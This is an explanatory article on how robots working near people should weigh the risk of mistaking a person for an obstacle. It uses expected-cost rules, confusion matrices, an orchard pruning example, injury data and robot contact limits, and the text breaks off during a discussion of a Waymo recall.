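# How a robot should act when it may be mistaking a person for an obstacle

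## Why the two mistakes differ, and the terms needed to discuss them

A robot that works near people has to choose its movements from sensor data, which often don't show whether a shape ahead is a person or a thing. It can mistake a person for a thing and keep moving, or mistake a thing for a person and stop unnecessarily. The first mistake can kill someone, while the second usually wastes a little time. Because of this difference, the design problem is largely to decide how unlikely it must be that the shape is a person before the robot may carry on, and what the robot should do in the meantime.

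An accident in November 2023 at a plant in Goseong, in South Korea's South Gyeongsang province, looked at first like a pure case of the first mistake. A robot that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets crushed a man in his forties who had come to check its sensors. *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (The Korea Times, 2023) reported that the robot "appears to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box", relying on the Yonhap news agency, which cited the police. *Man crushed to death by robot in South Korea* (BBC) gave the same account and added that trouble with the robot's sensor had already delayed a test run by two days.

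The police gave a different account on 9 November. Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local station, described a simple machine that puts boxes on pallets, with no advanced AI, as The Star reported in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). A second officer, who spoke anonymously because they lacked authorisation, said that the sensors identify boxes and that security video showed the man approaching with a box, which probably set off the arm. In the version CBS News published as *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the same officer said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The police thought human error was more likely than a machine fault, but they were still checking for defects. All of this is preliminary, and the reports disagree on the day. The police said the man died on Tuesday evening, while the BBC reported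 that he was at work late on Wednesday.

The two versions call for different remedies. If the robot took the man for a box, a better classifier might have saved him. If the officer is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, but the robot had no way to register that someone was holding it, so a more accurate box detector would not have saved him.

### From sensor to motion

Many robots do have a category for people, but they can still miss a person at several points between the sensor and the motors. A camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) supplies raw data. A detector finds and locates the regions that seem to contain an object. A classifier, now usually a neural network, gives each region a class probability for every class on its list, such as person, branch or post. This is the probability, given the sensor data, that the object belongs to that class.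 A rule then turns those probabilities into a single label. The planner uses the label and the position to choose a path and a speed, and the controller moves the wheels or the arm. Some systems merge a few of these steps, but the order is a fair guide to where information is lost.

Much of the information about a classifier's uncertainty is lost when it assigns a single label. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, examine this step for networks that classify every pixel of a street scene. The usual rule picks the class with the highest probability. They point out that this is the best rule only if all confusions are equally bad, so that mistaking a person for road counts the same as mistaking a building for a tree. Few people would accept that, since, as the paper notes, a needless emergency stop is a much weaker harm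 than overlooking somebody in the street. When the network is very uncertain, the rule also tends to favour classes that are common in the data. People are rare in the data, so in those cases the rule makes the network more likely to miss them.

The label also leaves out how confident the classifier was. A shape that is 51% likely to be a branch and one that is 99.9% likely to be a branch are both labelled "branch". As Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) describe in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, if the perception component passes on only the most likely class, the control component, which chooses the motion, assumes that this class is correct.

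The detector can also miss a person at an earlier stage. Later steps can't correct this, because they have no detected object to assign a class probability to. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) includes a survey of safety systems for orchard robots, including an autonomous tractor whose obstacle detection had blind spots under the forward sensors, along the sides and at the rear. Cameras and lidar can also fail to detect objects that are partly out of view, and in an orchard, a person stepping into the vehicle's path may be half hidden by a tree, a post, weeds or a bin.

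In other cases the detector finds something but the classifier mislabels it. Such errors are hard to avoid among vegetation when a robot uses only lidar. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017), a study of person detection in orchards, notes that lidar alone cannot distinguish people from some plants that a vehicle should drive over.

A correct label can also arrive too late to be useful. The cameras on Pezzementi and colleagues' vehicles took 7.5 images a second, so a vehicle moving at one metre per second would travel about 13 centimetres between images. If its software waits for three more images before it settles on "person", the vehicle travels another 40 centimetres before it begins to brake. An evaluation that scores each image separately would still count the label as correct despite this delay.

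### Counting the mistakes

A few terms help describe how well a system tells people from obstacles. Suppose an orchard machine encounters 1,000 upright shapes while working, and someone later uses the recordings to establish what each one was. Two were people, and the other 998 were branches, trunks and posts, all called "branch" here for short.

The base rate is how often such a shape turns out to be a person at this place and time, before anyone considers the sensor data. Here it is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. It would be higher with a pruning crew in the next row and lower at three in the morning. A missed person (a false negative) is a person the system fails to detect or takes for something else. A false alarm (a false positive) is something the system wrongly takes for a person, and if the machine halts because of it, that halt is an unnecessary stop. Recall is the share of real persons that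 the system detects. Precision is the share of its "person" reports that are right. Accuracy is the share of all shapes that get the correct label.

All of these can be calculated from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a detector reports each true class as each possible class. With two classes, the matrix has four numbers. The table below gives these numbers, one row per detector, for three imaginary detectors that each classified the same 1,000 shapes.

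| Detector | Persons reported as "person" | Persons reported as "branch" | Branches reported as "person" | Branches reported as "branch" | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 998 | 99.8% | 0% | undefined |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 996 | 99.8% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 2 | 0 | 18 | 980 | 98.2% | 100% | 10% |

Detector A ignores the data and answers "branch" every time. It is 99.8% accurate, but it misses every person. Its precision is undefined because it never reports a person. Detector B has the same accuracy and misses nobody; both of its mistakes are branches reported as people. Accuracy doesn't distinguish A from B because each made two mistakes, and accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. Detector C is the least accurate of the three, but anyone who had to stand in that row would prefer it to A.

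However, nine out of ten of C's "person" reports are wrong, even though it gets 98.2% of the branches right. People are so rare in the orchard that even a small error rate on branches produces more false alarms than there are people to find. Precision therefore depends heavily on the base rate, and a figure from one setting may be a poor guide to another. The benchmark that Pezzementi and colleagues released has 76,000 labelled images with people and 19,000 without, so about four in five show somebody. If 800 of the 1,000 shapes were people, C's precision would be above 99% with the same error rates, compared with 10% in the orchard. Recall does not change with the base rate, as long as people are equally hard to see in both settings.

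Recall and precision also trade off against each other, and the balance depends largely on the rule that chooses the label. Chan and colleagues ran one trained network on one set of street images and changed only that rule. Under the usual highest-probability rule, the network found 94.98% of the person pixels in the street area ahead of the car, with a precision of 89.87%. Under a rule that penalised overlooking people much more severely, recall rose to 99.81% and precision fell to 41.12%. A third rule, which put the car's own passenger first, gave a precision of 93.88% and a recall of 70.07%. Chan and colleagues describe the weights behind the second and third rules as ad hoc, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the change. They also counted pixels rather than people, and missing 5% of person pixels does not necessarily mean missing 5% of the people. The network mostly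 missed small parts of people who were partly out of view, for instance behind a car.

A designer can reduce missed persons by accepting more false alarms, but must decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed person. The confusion matrix doesn't include that judgment, so the designer also needs a loss table, which states how bad each action would be for each thing the object might be.

A confusion matrix includes only the people somebody counted. There might also be a third worker in the orchard, so deep in the foliage that the detector never outlined him. If the 1,000 shapes are the ones the detector picked out, he is not among them, and detector C's recall comes out as 100% when it should be two out of three. Badithela and colleagues avoid this gap in their example of a car passing a pavement by including "empty" as a possible report alongside "pedestrian" and "other object",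 so a pedestrian the system overlooks completely is still counted. For a real machine, somebody has to search the recordings for people independently of the detector.

Two people is also a very small sample. A detector that misses half of all people would still find both of them a quarter of the time, if the two cases are independent. B's perfect recall is therefore weak evidence that B is safe, though A's recall of zero is enough to reject A.

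### The shape in the orchard

The people the street network partly missed were those not fully in view, and people in orchards are often partly hidden. Pezzementi and colleagues recorded people in apple and orange orchards from a tractor and a pickup truck. Workers there crouch, bend over and climb ladders. Branches cover them from the side and undergrowth from below. Wind moves the foliage, so movement is a poor sign of a person, and the scene looks different from season to season. Colour can help, since clothing often stands out against green and brown. The success of three leading approaches to urban pedestrian detection did not transfer directly to orchards. Detectors have improved since these 2017 results, but branches still block the view of people.

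Keeping everyone out does not fully solve the problem either. Pezzementi and colleagues write that even heavily automated farms typically still have people on site and loose perimeters. The machine also cannot avoid everything it meets, because autonomous vehicles in orchards frequently have to push through branches.

The difficulty is worse when the robot carries a cutting tool. *Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot for pruning apple and cherry trees, with a wheeled base and an arm that has a pruning tool and a camera at its end. The commercial motive is strong, since pruning during the trees' dormant season can account for up to a quarter of annual labour costs in a high-density apple orchard. One of the two tree shapes the robot is meant for is the "upright fruiting offshoot", a way of growing cherries. Upright shapes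 are normal in a row of these trees, and the robot's task is to bring the tool up to a branch and cut. A pruning robot that mistakes a person for a branch may therefore approach them with a blade, whereas a delivery robot that made the same mistake would steer around them.

The running example is a simplified machine of this kind. It moves along a row of trees with its cutting tool on. An upright shape stands ahead among the branches. It is partly covered, about as tall as a person, and not moving. It may be a limb of the tree or a worker standing still with one arm up in the canopy. The detector has picked it out, and the classifier has given some probability to "person" and some to "branch". The base rate for shapes like this one is 2 in 1,000, from the count above.

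The machine can do one of five things. It can continue as if the shape were a branch, which is right 998 times out of 1,000 and may maim somebody the other two times. It can slow down, which leaves the tool running but gives the sensors more time before the machine reaches the shape. It can stop, which loses time if the shape is a branch. It can ask its supervisor, the person on site or at a remote desk who oversees it, and wait for a reply. Or it can sound a warning to bystanders, meaning anyone nearby who does not oversee the machine. A worker who hears the warning can step away or call out, but a worker wearing ear protection may do neither, and the machine cannot distinguish that lack of response from a branch's.

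## Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

Three of the orchard machine's options (continuing, slowing down and stopping) are enough to show how probabilities and costs combine to determine the action. The unit in the loss table below is the cost of slowing down for a branch. The figures are illustrative, and the maker of a real machine would have to justify its own.

| Action | Cost if the shape is a person | Cost if the shape is a branch |
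|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | 0 |
| Slow down | 500 | 1 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 |

Continuing towards a person costs 10,000 because the cutting tool may maim them. Slowing down costs 500 because the machine may still hurt them, but an accident is less likely and probably less severe. Stopping costs 10 in lost time, whatever the shape is.

To find the expected cost of an action, multiply its cost for each possible object by the probability of that object, and add up the results. The robot then takes the action with the smallest sum. In symbols, L(a, k) is the cost of action a when the true object is k, and p(k) is the class probability of k. The robot chooses the action a with the lowest value of

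R(a) = Σₖ L(a, k) × p(k)

Suppose the classifier gives "person" a probability of 1% and "branch" 99%. Continuing has an expected cost of 10,000 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.99 = 100. Slowing down has an expected cost of 500 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99 = 5.99, and stopping has an expected cost of 10. Slowing down has the lowest expected cost, so the robot should slow down even though the shape is probably a branch.

This seems less odd when considering 100 such shapes, of which about 99 are branches and one is a worker. Driving past them all at full speed costs 10,000, all because of the worker. Slowing down for all 100 costs 599, and stopping costs 1,000.

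The rule comes from statistical decision theory, which studies how to choose an action when the state of the world is uncertain. Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues take it from a 2006 robotics textbook and treat it as standard in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*. In machine learning, a common reference is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which applies the rule to classifiers whose mistakes differ in cost. His example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. He also pointed out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision, so the orchard table can be in dollars or minutes as long as the ratios are right.

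### One threshold for two actions

A machine that can only continue or stop needs a single action threshold. Let p be the probability that the shape is a person, and suppose for the moment that correct actions cost nothing. Continuing is then costly only if the shape is a person, so its expected cost is p × miss cost. Stopping is costly only if the shape is a branch, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × false-alarm cost. The two are equal when

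p = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

Stopping has the lower expected cost when the probability that the object is a person is above a threshold. The threshold depends on the relative costs of a miss (treating a person as an obstacle) and a false alarm (treating an obstacle as a person). If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%, and the robot acts on the more likely class. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%.

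In the orchard, stopping for a person is correct but still costs 10. The formula also works here if each cost in it is the extra cost of the wrong action over the right one. Stopping for a branch costs 10 more than continuing, and continuing toward a person costs 9,990 more than stopping. The threshold is therefore 10 / (10 + 9,990), so this machine should stop whenever the chance of a person is above 0.1%.

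Stopping should have the same cost whether or not a person is there, even though stopping for a person is the right action. Elkan found a cost table that broke this rule, published with a German data set on bank loans. It assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted. Both entries should be equal, because the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. Whoever wrote the table had counted a lost profit as a cost in one column and measured from a different starting point in the other. In the orchard, entering 0 instead of 10 for stopping in front of a person would barely move the threshold, because 10 is tiny next to 10,000. The error would matter more for a machine whose stops are nearly as costly as its accidents.

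### Two thresholds for three actions

With slowing down as a third option, the expected costs are 10,000p for continuing, 1 + 499p for slowing down and 10 for stopping. Continuing and slowing down have equal expected costs at p = 1/9,501, or about 0.0105%. Slowing down and stopping have equal expected costs at p = 9/499, or about 1.8%. The robot should continue below the lower threshold, slow down between the two and stop above the higher one.

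| Probability of a person | Continue | Slow down | Stop | Best of the three | Best without slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.5 | 1.02 | 10 | Continue | Continue |
| 0.05% | 5 | 1.25 | 10 | Slow down | Continue |
| 0.2% (the base rate) | 20 | 2.00 | 10 | Slow down | Stop |
| 1% | 100 | 5.99 | 10 | Slow down | Stop |
| 5% | 500 | 25.95 | 10 | Stop | Stop |

Between 0.0105% and 0.1%, the extra option makes the machine slow down where the two-action machine would have driven on. Between 0.1% and 1.8%, it keeps the machine moving where the two-action machine would have stopped. This puts a worker who really is there in more danger, but the rule still selects it because of the time saved on all the branches.

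How acceptable that is depends heavily on the cost of 500 that the table gives for slowing down in front of a person. If that cost were 5,000, the machine would stop above 0.18%. If it were more than about 9,000, slowing down would never have the lowest expected cost, and the machine would go back to the single threshold of 0.1%. A designer therefore needs to know how much harm the machine can do to a person at reduced speed with its cutter running.

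The table can also have rows for other actions, such as asking the supervisor. *CATWAY* (2026) sets costs this way for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it.

### Why the costs belong to actions

The orchard table pairs each action with each true object. Many studies of perception instead pair each label with each true object, and so assign a cost to calling a person a branch. But the harm from that mistake depends on how the robot acts on the label. The person is in great danger if the planner responds to "branch" by driving on, but the cost is much lower if it slows down near every upright shape anyway.

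In Elkan's paper, predicting a class means acting as if that class were true. This works well with two classes and two actions, because each label stands for one action. It fails when the machine can also slow down. At a 1% chance of a person, slowing down is the best action, but the machine would not choose it if it knew the object was a person or knew it was a branch. A table with only those two labels therefore has no row for slowing down.

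The same mistake can also have different costs in different machines. For a self-driving car, Grimmett and colleagues assign a very high cost to going ahead when something is in the car's path, and a lower one to stopping needlessly. For automatic emergency braking in a car with a human driver, they assign a very high cost to an unnecessary emergency stop and a lower one to a missed chance to brake, presumably because the driver can still brake. A cost based only on the label would therefore be wrong for one of the two systems.

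A well-chosen table is of little use if the perception software reports only the most likely class. Suppose the orchard classifier gives 800 of 1,000 upright shapes a 0.001% chance of being a person and the other 200 a 1% chance. If those probabilities are right, about two of the shapes are people, which matches the base rate, but the software labels all 1,000 "branch".

A planner that treats this label as certain drives past every shape at full speed, at an expected cost of 20,080. Nearly all of that cost comes from the 200 doubtful shapes. A better planner might use past records showing that about 2 in 1,000 "branches" are people. It can't distinguish the doubtful shapes from the rest, so it slows down for all of them, at an expected cost of 2,002. A planner that receives the probabilities slows down only for the 200 doubtful shapes and drives past the other 800 at full speed. Its expected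 cost is 1,278, and it slows down a fifth as often as the second planner.

Perception software could instead report "person" whenever the probability is above 0.1%. That would flag the 200 doubtful shapes, but the planner still couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 60% chance, which call for different actions. The threshold would also be fixed in software that may not have access to the machine's speed or whether the cutter is on. Both affect how much harm a collision would do, so the threshold should change with them.

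### Three sets of costs for one street scene

A 2019 street-scene experiment by Chan and colleagues showed how much costs can change what a system reports. Their network, DeepLabv3+, gives every pixel a probability for each of 19 classes. The images came from Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled city scenes.

They compared three labelling rules, each based on a table of costs called a cost matrix. Each rule gives a pixel the label with the lowest expected cost. The first table made every confusion equally costly, which gives the usual rule of choosing the most probable label. The "altruistic" table put the heaviest penalties on overlooking other people in traffic, especially pedestrians, and the "egoistic" table protected only the passenger in the car. To limit the number of entries, they sorted the classes into six groups. The entries in the two unequal tables were powers of ten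 between 1 and 1,000.

The table below compares the earlier results for person pixels on the road with those for the part of the image where the pavement usually is.

| Costs | Recall, road | Precision, road | Recall, pavement | Precision, pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 94.98% | 89.87% | 93.93% | 88.36% |
| Favouring pedestrians | 99.81% | 41.12% | 99.86% | 39.42% |
| Favouring passengers | 70.07% | 93.88% | 54.81% | 95.07% |

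Favouring passengers harmed the detection of people even more on the pavement than on the road, leaving almost half of the person pixels there undetected. In the road region, it also raised the recall of building pixels from 94.94% to 99.93% but cut their precision from 80.99% to 15.15%. Hitting a building would hurt the passenger, so the rule labelled many pixels as building that were something else.

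Chan and colleagues also discuss a rule that assigns a higher cost to overlooking a class the rarer that class is. It detects more objects from rare classes but also produces many more false alarms. In the orchard, it would set the threshold for "person" at the base rate of 0.2%. That threshold would depend only on how rare people are, so a weed as rare as a worker would get the same one.

The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of costs matters, since nothing else changed between the rows of the table. It is weaker evidence about safety because the costs were assigned to pairs of label and true class, and Chan and colleagues left open how their rules would affect later steps such as combining sensors and planning a path. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a car would brake for many or few of the pixels wrongly labeled as a person.

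### Cost-based perception since then

Costs can also be included earlier, while the network is learning. *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) had already tried this on street images, with a training method that favoured valuable classes such as pedestrians and cars. For the learning methods he studied, Elkan had recommended the simpler approach of training the classifier on the data as they are and using the costs only when choosing the action.

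Recent results give some reason to be cautious about cost-weighted training. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) trained classifiers to predict a simulated robot's navigation failures, assigning a cost of 1 to a path deviation, 5 to a near-miss and 25 to a collision. With one simple classifier, weighting the training examples by these costs raised the recall of near-misses from 85.1% to 98.5%. An adaptive version, which also increased the weights with speed, closeness to obstacles and sensor noise, reached 99.8%.

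The false-positive rate, the share of harmless moments that set off an alarm, also rose, from 14.3% to 33.3% with fixed weights and to 49.9% with adaptive ones. When Ferzana held it at about 33% for both weighted versions, their recall was almost identical, at 98.4% and 98.6%. The adaptive weights had mostly made the classifier more likely to raise an alarm and had done little to help it tell danger from safety. A designer can often make a classifier raise more alarms just by lowering its threshold.

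In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) leave a camera detector as it is and change only the threshold for keeping a detection. The user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. The system keeps a detection if its probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). This is the two-action formula with a false-alarm cost of 1 and a miss cost of λ.

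They also calculated the cost ratio implied by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number and which many researchers use to tune detectors. For this detector, tuning for the best F1 score amounts to a λ of about 1.8, so a missed object counts for less than two false alarms. The orchard machine with only two actions has a ratio of 999. Anyone who tunes a person detector for F1 has therefore accepted, probably without noticing, a cost ratio that few people would defend.

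Taylor and colleagues' work is at an early stage, and they have yet to carry out part of their evaluation. The largest λ they plan to report is 100, well below the orchard ratio. Their system also assigns costs to keeping or dropping a detection, regardless of what the car then does. No value of λ can recover the 11–18% of objects that their detector never outlines.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) instead starts from the planner, testing how it would react to hypothetical objects and using the results to decide which areas the perception system should examine more closely. On three driving datasets, the method had the highest precision and F1 score of those compared while processing only 6–8% of the pixels. This approach is closer to the orchard table, where identifying a doubtful shape matters only if doing so could change the action.

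### Whether the machine would stop all the time

A machine with a threshold of 0.1% might hardly ever move if it can only continue or stop. The base rate in the orchard is 0.2%, twice the threshold, so the machine stops at every upright shape unless the sensor data at least halve that probability. Among the 1,000 shapes described above, it would stop for the 200 doubtful ones, and about 198 of those would be branches.

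Ferzana's results lend the objection some support. In a second simulation, which included collisions, the adaptive weights raised the recall of collisions from 85.0% to 98.4%, but they also raised the false-positive rate from 23.5% to 79.9%. A robot that stopped at every alarm would get very little done. Ferzana considers this setting defensible only where collisions are catastrophic. For most uses the fixed weights are more practical, with a recall of 96.6% and a false-positive rate of 41.3%.

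However, a robot can raise even more false alarms when its designer assigns no cost to them. Taylor and colleagues first tried to limit the average share of missed objects to 20%, and accepted however many false alarms that required. The number ranged from 1.6 to 117 per image and was highest at night. An expected-cost rule would not allow that many if the extra detections weren't worth it. A fixed recall target is therefore more likely to paralyse a robot than a high miss cost is.

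Slowing down removes most of the unnecessary stops. The three-action machine would not stop for any of the 1,000 shapes above, because 1% is below its stopping threshold of 1.8%. With a different mix of 1,000 shapes, it would stop at most about 110 times, provided that its probabilities are right. The probabilities would then add up to about two, the expected number of people, and each shape it stopped for would account for at least 0.018 of that total. At a threshold of 0.1%, the same calculation allows about 2,000 stops, which is more than the number of shapes, so it sets no limit.

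That proviso matters because the rule depends on differences between very small probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses the same threshold formula and warns that a fixed threshold cannot guarantee error rates when the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Grimmett and colleagues found an example of this when they compared several types of classifier in stop-or-go decisions, with a false-alarm cost of 1 and a miss cost that rose from 1 to 10 million. The support vector machine seemed especially prone to catastrophic decisions.

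They later published a correction explaining that a software setting had kept their support vector machines from returning any probability between roughly one in a million and 0.25%. Some objects that belonged in this range had received probabilities below it. Once they fixed the setting, the differences between the classifiers no longer had a consistent effect on the decisions. Both 0.0105% and 0.1% fall within the missing range, so an orchard machine with the same fault might drive at full speed past shapes for which it should slow down.

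Even with sound probabilities, the three-action machine would often slow down. It keeps its speed only if the probability of a person is below about a nineteenth of the base rate. The sensor data must therefore be about 19 times as likely if the object is a branch as if it is a person, which may be hard to achieve for a half-hidden shape. Slowing down for all 998 branches would cost 998 units, about as much as 100 stops or a tenth of the cost of continuing towards one person.

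A grower who can't accept that pace probably thinks that slowing down costs more than 1. Grimmett and colleagues advise designers to check whether the costs are correct instead of adjusting them until the robot behaves as they want. If slowing down for a branch really cost 5, the machine would continue up to a probability of about 0.053%, so it would slow down less often. But it would also stop above about 1.0% instead of 1.8%, because slowing down would have less of an advantage over stopping.

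## Where the cost figures come from

The largest entry in the orchard's loss table, 10,000 for continuing towards a person, has so far been an assumption. To justify such a figure, a designer can split it into the chance that the machine touches the person, the chance of each injury if it does, and the cost of that injury:

cost of continuing = P(contact) × Σ P(injury | contact) × cost of that injury

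The sum covers every possible injury, from a bruise to death. The maker has to measure the chance of contact, because it depends on the machine's stopping distance and on whether the person moves away or another safeguard stops the machine first. Researchers and governments have published figures for the other quantities, though mostly for roads and factories.

### Speed and injury on the road

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. They reweighted the sample to match national figures before fitting their curves, because crash databases over-represent severe cases. The table shows the impact speeds at which the chance of death reaches a given level.

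| Chance of death | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50.3 km/h |
| 25% | 59.2 km/h |
| 50% | 68.0 km/h |
| 75% | 77.1 km/h |
| 90% | 85.9 km/h |

A pedestrian hit by a vehicle at 32 km/h (20 mph) has about a 1% chance of dying and an 18% chance of a serious injury, such as a bone breaking through the skin, according to *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own research. A cost based on deaths alone would therefore miss most of the harm at low speed.

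To turn these chances into costs, a designer needs to put a dollar value on a death. Governments use the "value of a statistical life", which adds up what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses with a 2025 base year. The department also values travel time in its rulemaking, as its page *Economic Values Used in Analyses* explains, so a US regulator already compares deaths with delays.

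Monfort and Mueller also give the formula for their curve. For an average pedestrian and vehicle in their sample, the chance of death at an impact speed of v km/h is

P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.280 − 0.123 × (v − 42.79)))

This gives 8.4% at 50 km/h, a little below the table above, presumably because the printed coefficients are rounded. The next table uses this formula and the matching one for serious injuries to compare 50 km/h with 25 km/h. The last row assumes, for illustration, that a serious injury the person survives is a tenth as bad as a death.

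| If the vehicle hits the person | At 50 km/h | At 25 km/h | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of death | 8.4% | 0.42% | 20 times |
| Chance of serious injury or death | 55% | 11% | 5 times |
| Expected cost, deaths only | $1.19 million | $60,000 | 20 times |
| Expected cost, with serious injuries | $1.85 million | $210,000 | 9 times |

Suppose a delivery vehicle's loss table had 10,000 for continuing towards a person at 50 km/h. The entry for slowing to 25 km/h would be about 500 if only deaths counted, and about 1,100 with serious injuries included. The orchard table also happens to use 10,000 and 500. Replacing its 500 with 1,100 would lower the probability at which the orchard machine stops from 1.8% to about 0.8%. In practice, both entries would differ somewhat because a slower vehicle is also less likely to hit the person.

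This curve doesn't directly apply to the orchard machine. Monfort and Mueller left out children and impacts below 5 km/h, and a machine moving at one metre per second is travelling at only 3.6 km/h. The curve also describes people knocked over by a vehicle, while a worker crouching under a tree may end up beneath the wheels. In *Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road*, Koh, Hitosugi and colleagues (2021) studied 2,452 people in Japan who were hit by vehicles while lying on the road. Of these, 797 died, and the odds of death were already sharply higher at 10–20 km/h. By contrast, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives an average pedestrian hit at 15 km/h about a 0.1% chance of death.

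Converting the orchard entry of 10,000 into money gives another reason to doubt it. Suppose slowing down for a branch wastes six seconds of a machine that costs $60 an hour to run. One unit in the loss table is then worth ten cents, and 10,000 units are worth $1,000. At $14.2 million per death, $1,000 is the expected loss from a 1 in 14,200 chance of killing the worker, with no other injuries counted. The entry is therefore defensible only if something else, such as a bumper that cuts the power at first touch, nearly always prevents serious harm. If one encounter in 100 ended in death, the entry should be 1.42 million.

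### Contact limits for robot arms

For robot arms in factories, the main published figures are limits on how hard a robot may touch someone. They first appeared in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 includes the methods for contact unchanged in Annex M.

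The limits rest largely on a University of Mainz study that measured how much slow, sustained pressure it takes to cause pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force and pressure. Most of the limits are based on pain, so they are stricter than limits based on injury would be, but little can be learned about frail people from a sample of healthy adults.

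To get from force to speed, the specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R and moves at speed v, the body part has an effective mass m_H, and the spring stands for soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, the energy stored in the tissue is

E = ½ × (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H) × v²

Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter and the peak force to a half. Both reductions are much smaller than the twentyfold drop in road deaths, so a designer who scales the loss table by energy will get a different entry for slowing down than one who scales it by deaths.

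In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply such limits to a two-armed soldering robot, which they installed without a fence on a line that makes electric motors. When somebody comes near, the robot slows to 70% of its normal speed, and its faster arm then carries at most 0.295 joules. Their limits were 0.49 joules for a hand, 1.6 for the chest and 0.11 for the face. The arm's maximum energy is therefore 2.7 times the limit for the face, though they consider such contact unlikely because the robot works below head height. Slowing to 43% of normal speed would reduce the energy to that limit.

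This calculation assumes blunt contact, so the energy figures for a padded arm don't apply to the orchard machine's cutter. A blade concentrates the same force on a very small area, and even a light touch can exceed a pressure limit. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 excludes applications on mobile platforms, so the standard doesn't cover the orchard machine. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) also excludes places open to the public, so the limits can't simply be applied to a robot on a pavement.

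### What a false alarm costs

To estimate how much unnecessary stops slow production, Kim and colleagues recorded ten motors being made with workers nearby, then replayed the recordings under different safety rules. Their system, which uses a neural network to predict which parts of the space around the robot are occupied, added 9% to production time, or about 14 seconds to the normal 159 seconds per motor. A simpler rule, which stopped the robot whenever the laser scanner detected anything within 20 centimetres of the table, added 23%, or about 37 seconds.

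Some of this delay comes from stopping for real people, so only part of it is due to false alarms. Ten motors is also a small sample, and all of the researchers work for the robot's maker. Still, the difference of about 22 seconds between the two rules is a useful estimate of how much time a cruder trigger adds on one production line.

On a road, a needless hard stop can also cause a crash from behind. A designer can estimate this cost in the same way as the cost of hitting a pedestrian. If one needless stop in 10,000 led to a rear-end collision costing $50,000, each stop would carry an extra expected cost of $5. Ten seconds of a passenger's time, at $20 an hour, would add less than six cents, so almost the entire cost would come from the rare collision. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a needless stop may cost far more on a fast road than in an orchard, and why some designers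 hold back emergency braking for fear of false alarms.

Operators may also switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. For the earlier 1,000 orchard shapes, driving past everything costs about 18,800 units more than using the probabilities. Suppose each unnecessary stop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the operator turn off person detection for the next 1,000 shapes. That adds about 19 units to the cost of each unnecessary stop, raising it from 10 to 29. The machine would then stop only when the probability that a shape is a person exceeds about 5.4%, up from 1.8%.

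It is awkward to make a machine less careful around workers because its operator might misuse it. If the maker instead requires a supervisor's key to disable detection, most of the extra 19 units disappear and the machine can keep its lower threshold. The loss table shows roughly how much such a lock is worth.

### A low damage score for a utility pole

A 2024 recall showed that deployed systems can contain cost figures of this kind, and that the figures can be wrong. On 21 May that year, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. The car had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and maps of 672 vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, 2024).

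Waymo listed four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision to happen. The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". The pole stood within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface. It was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else near it that the car would have avoided.

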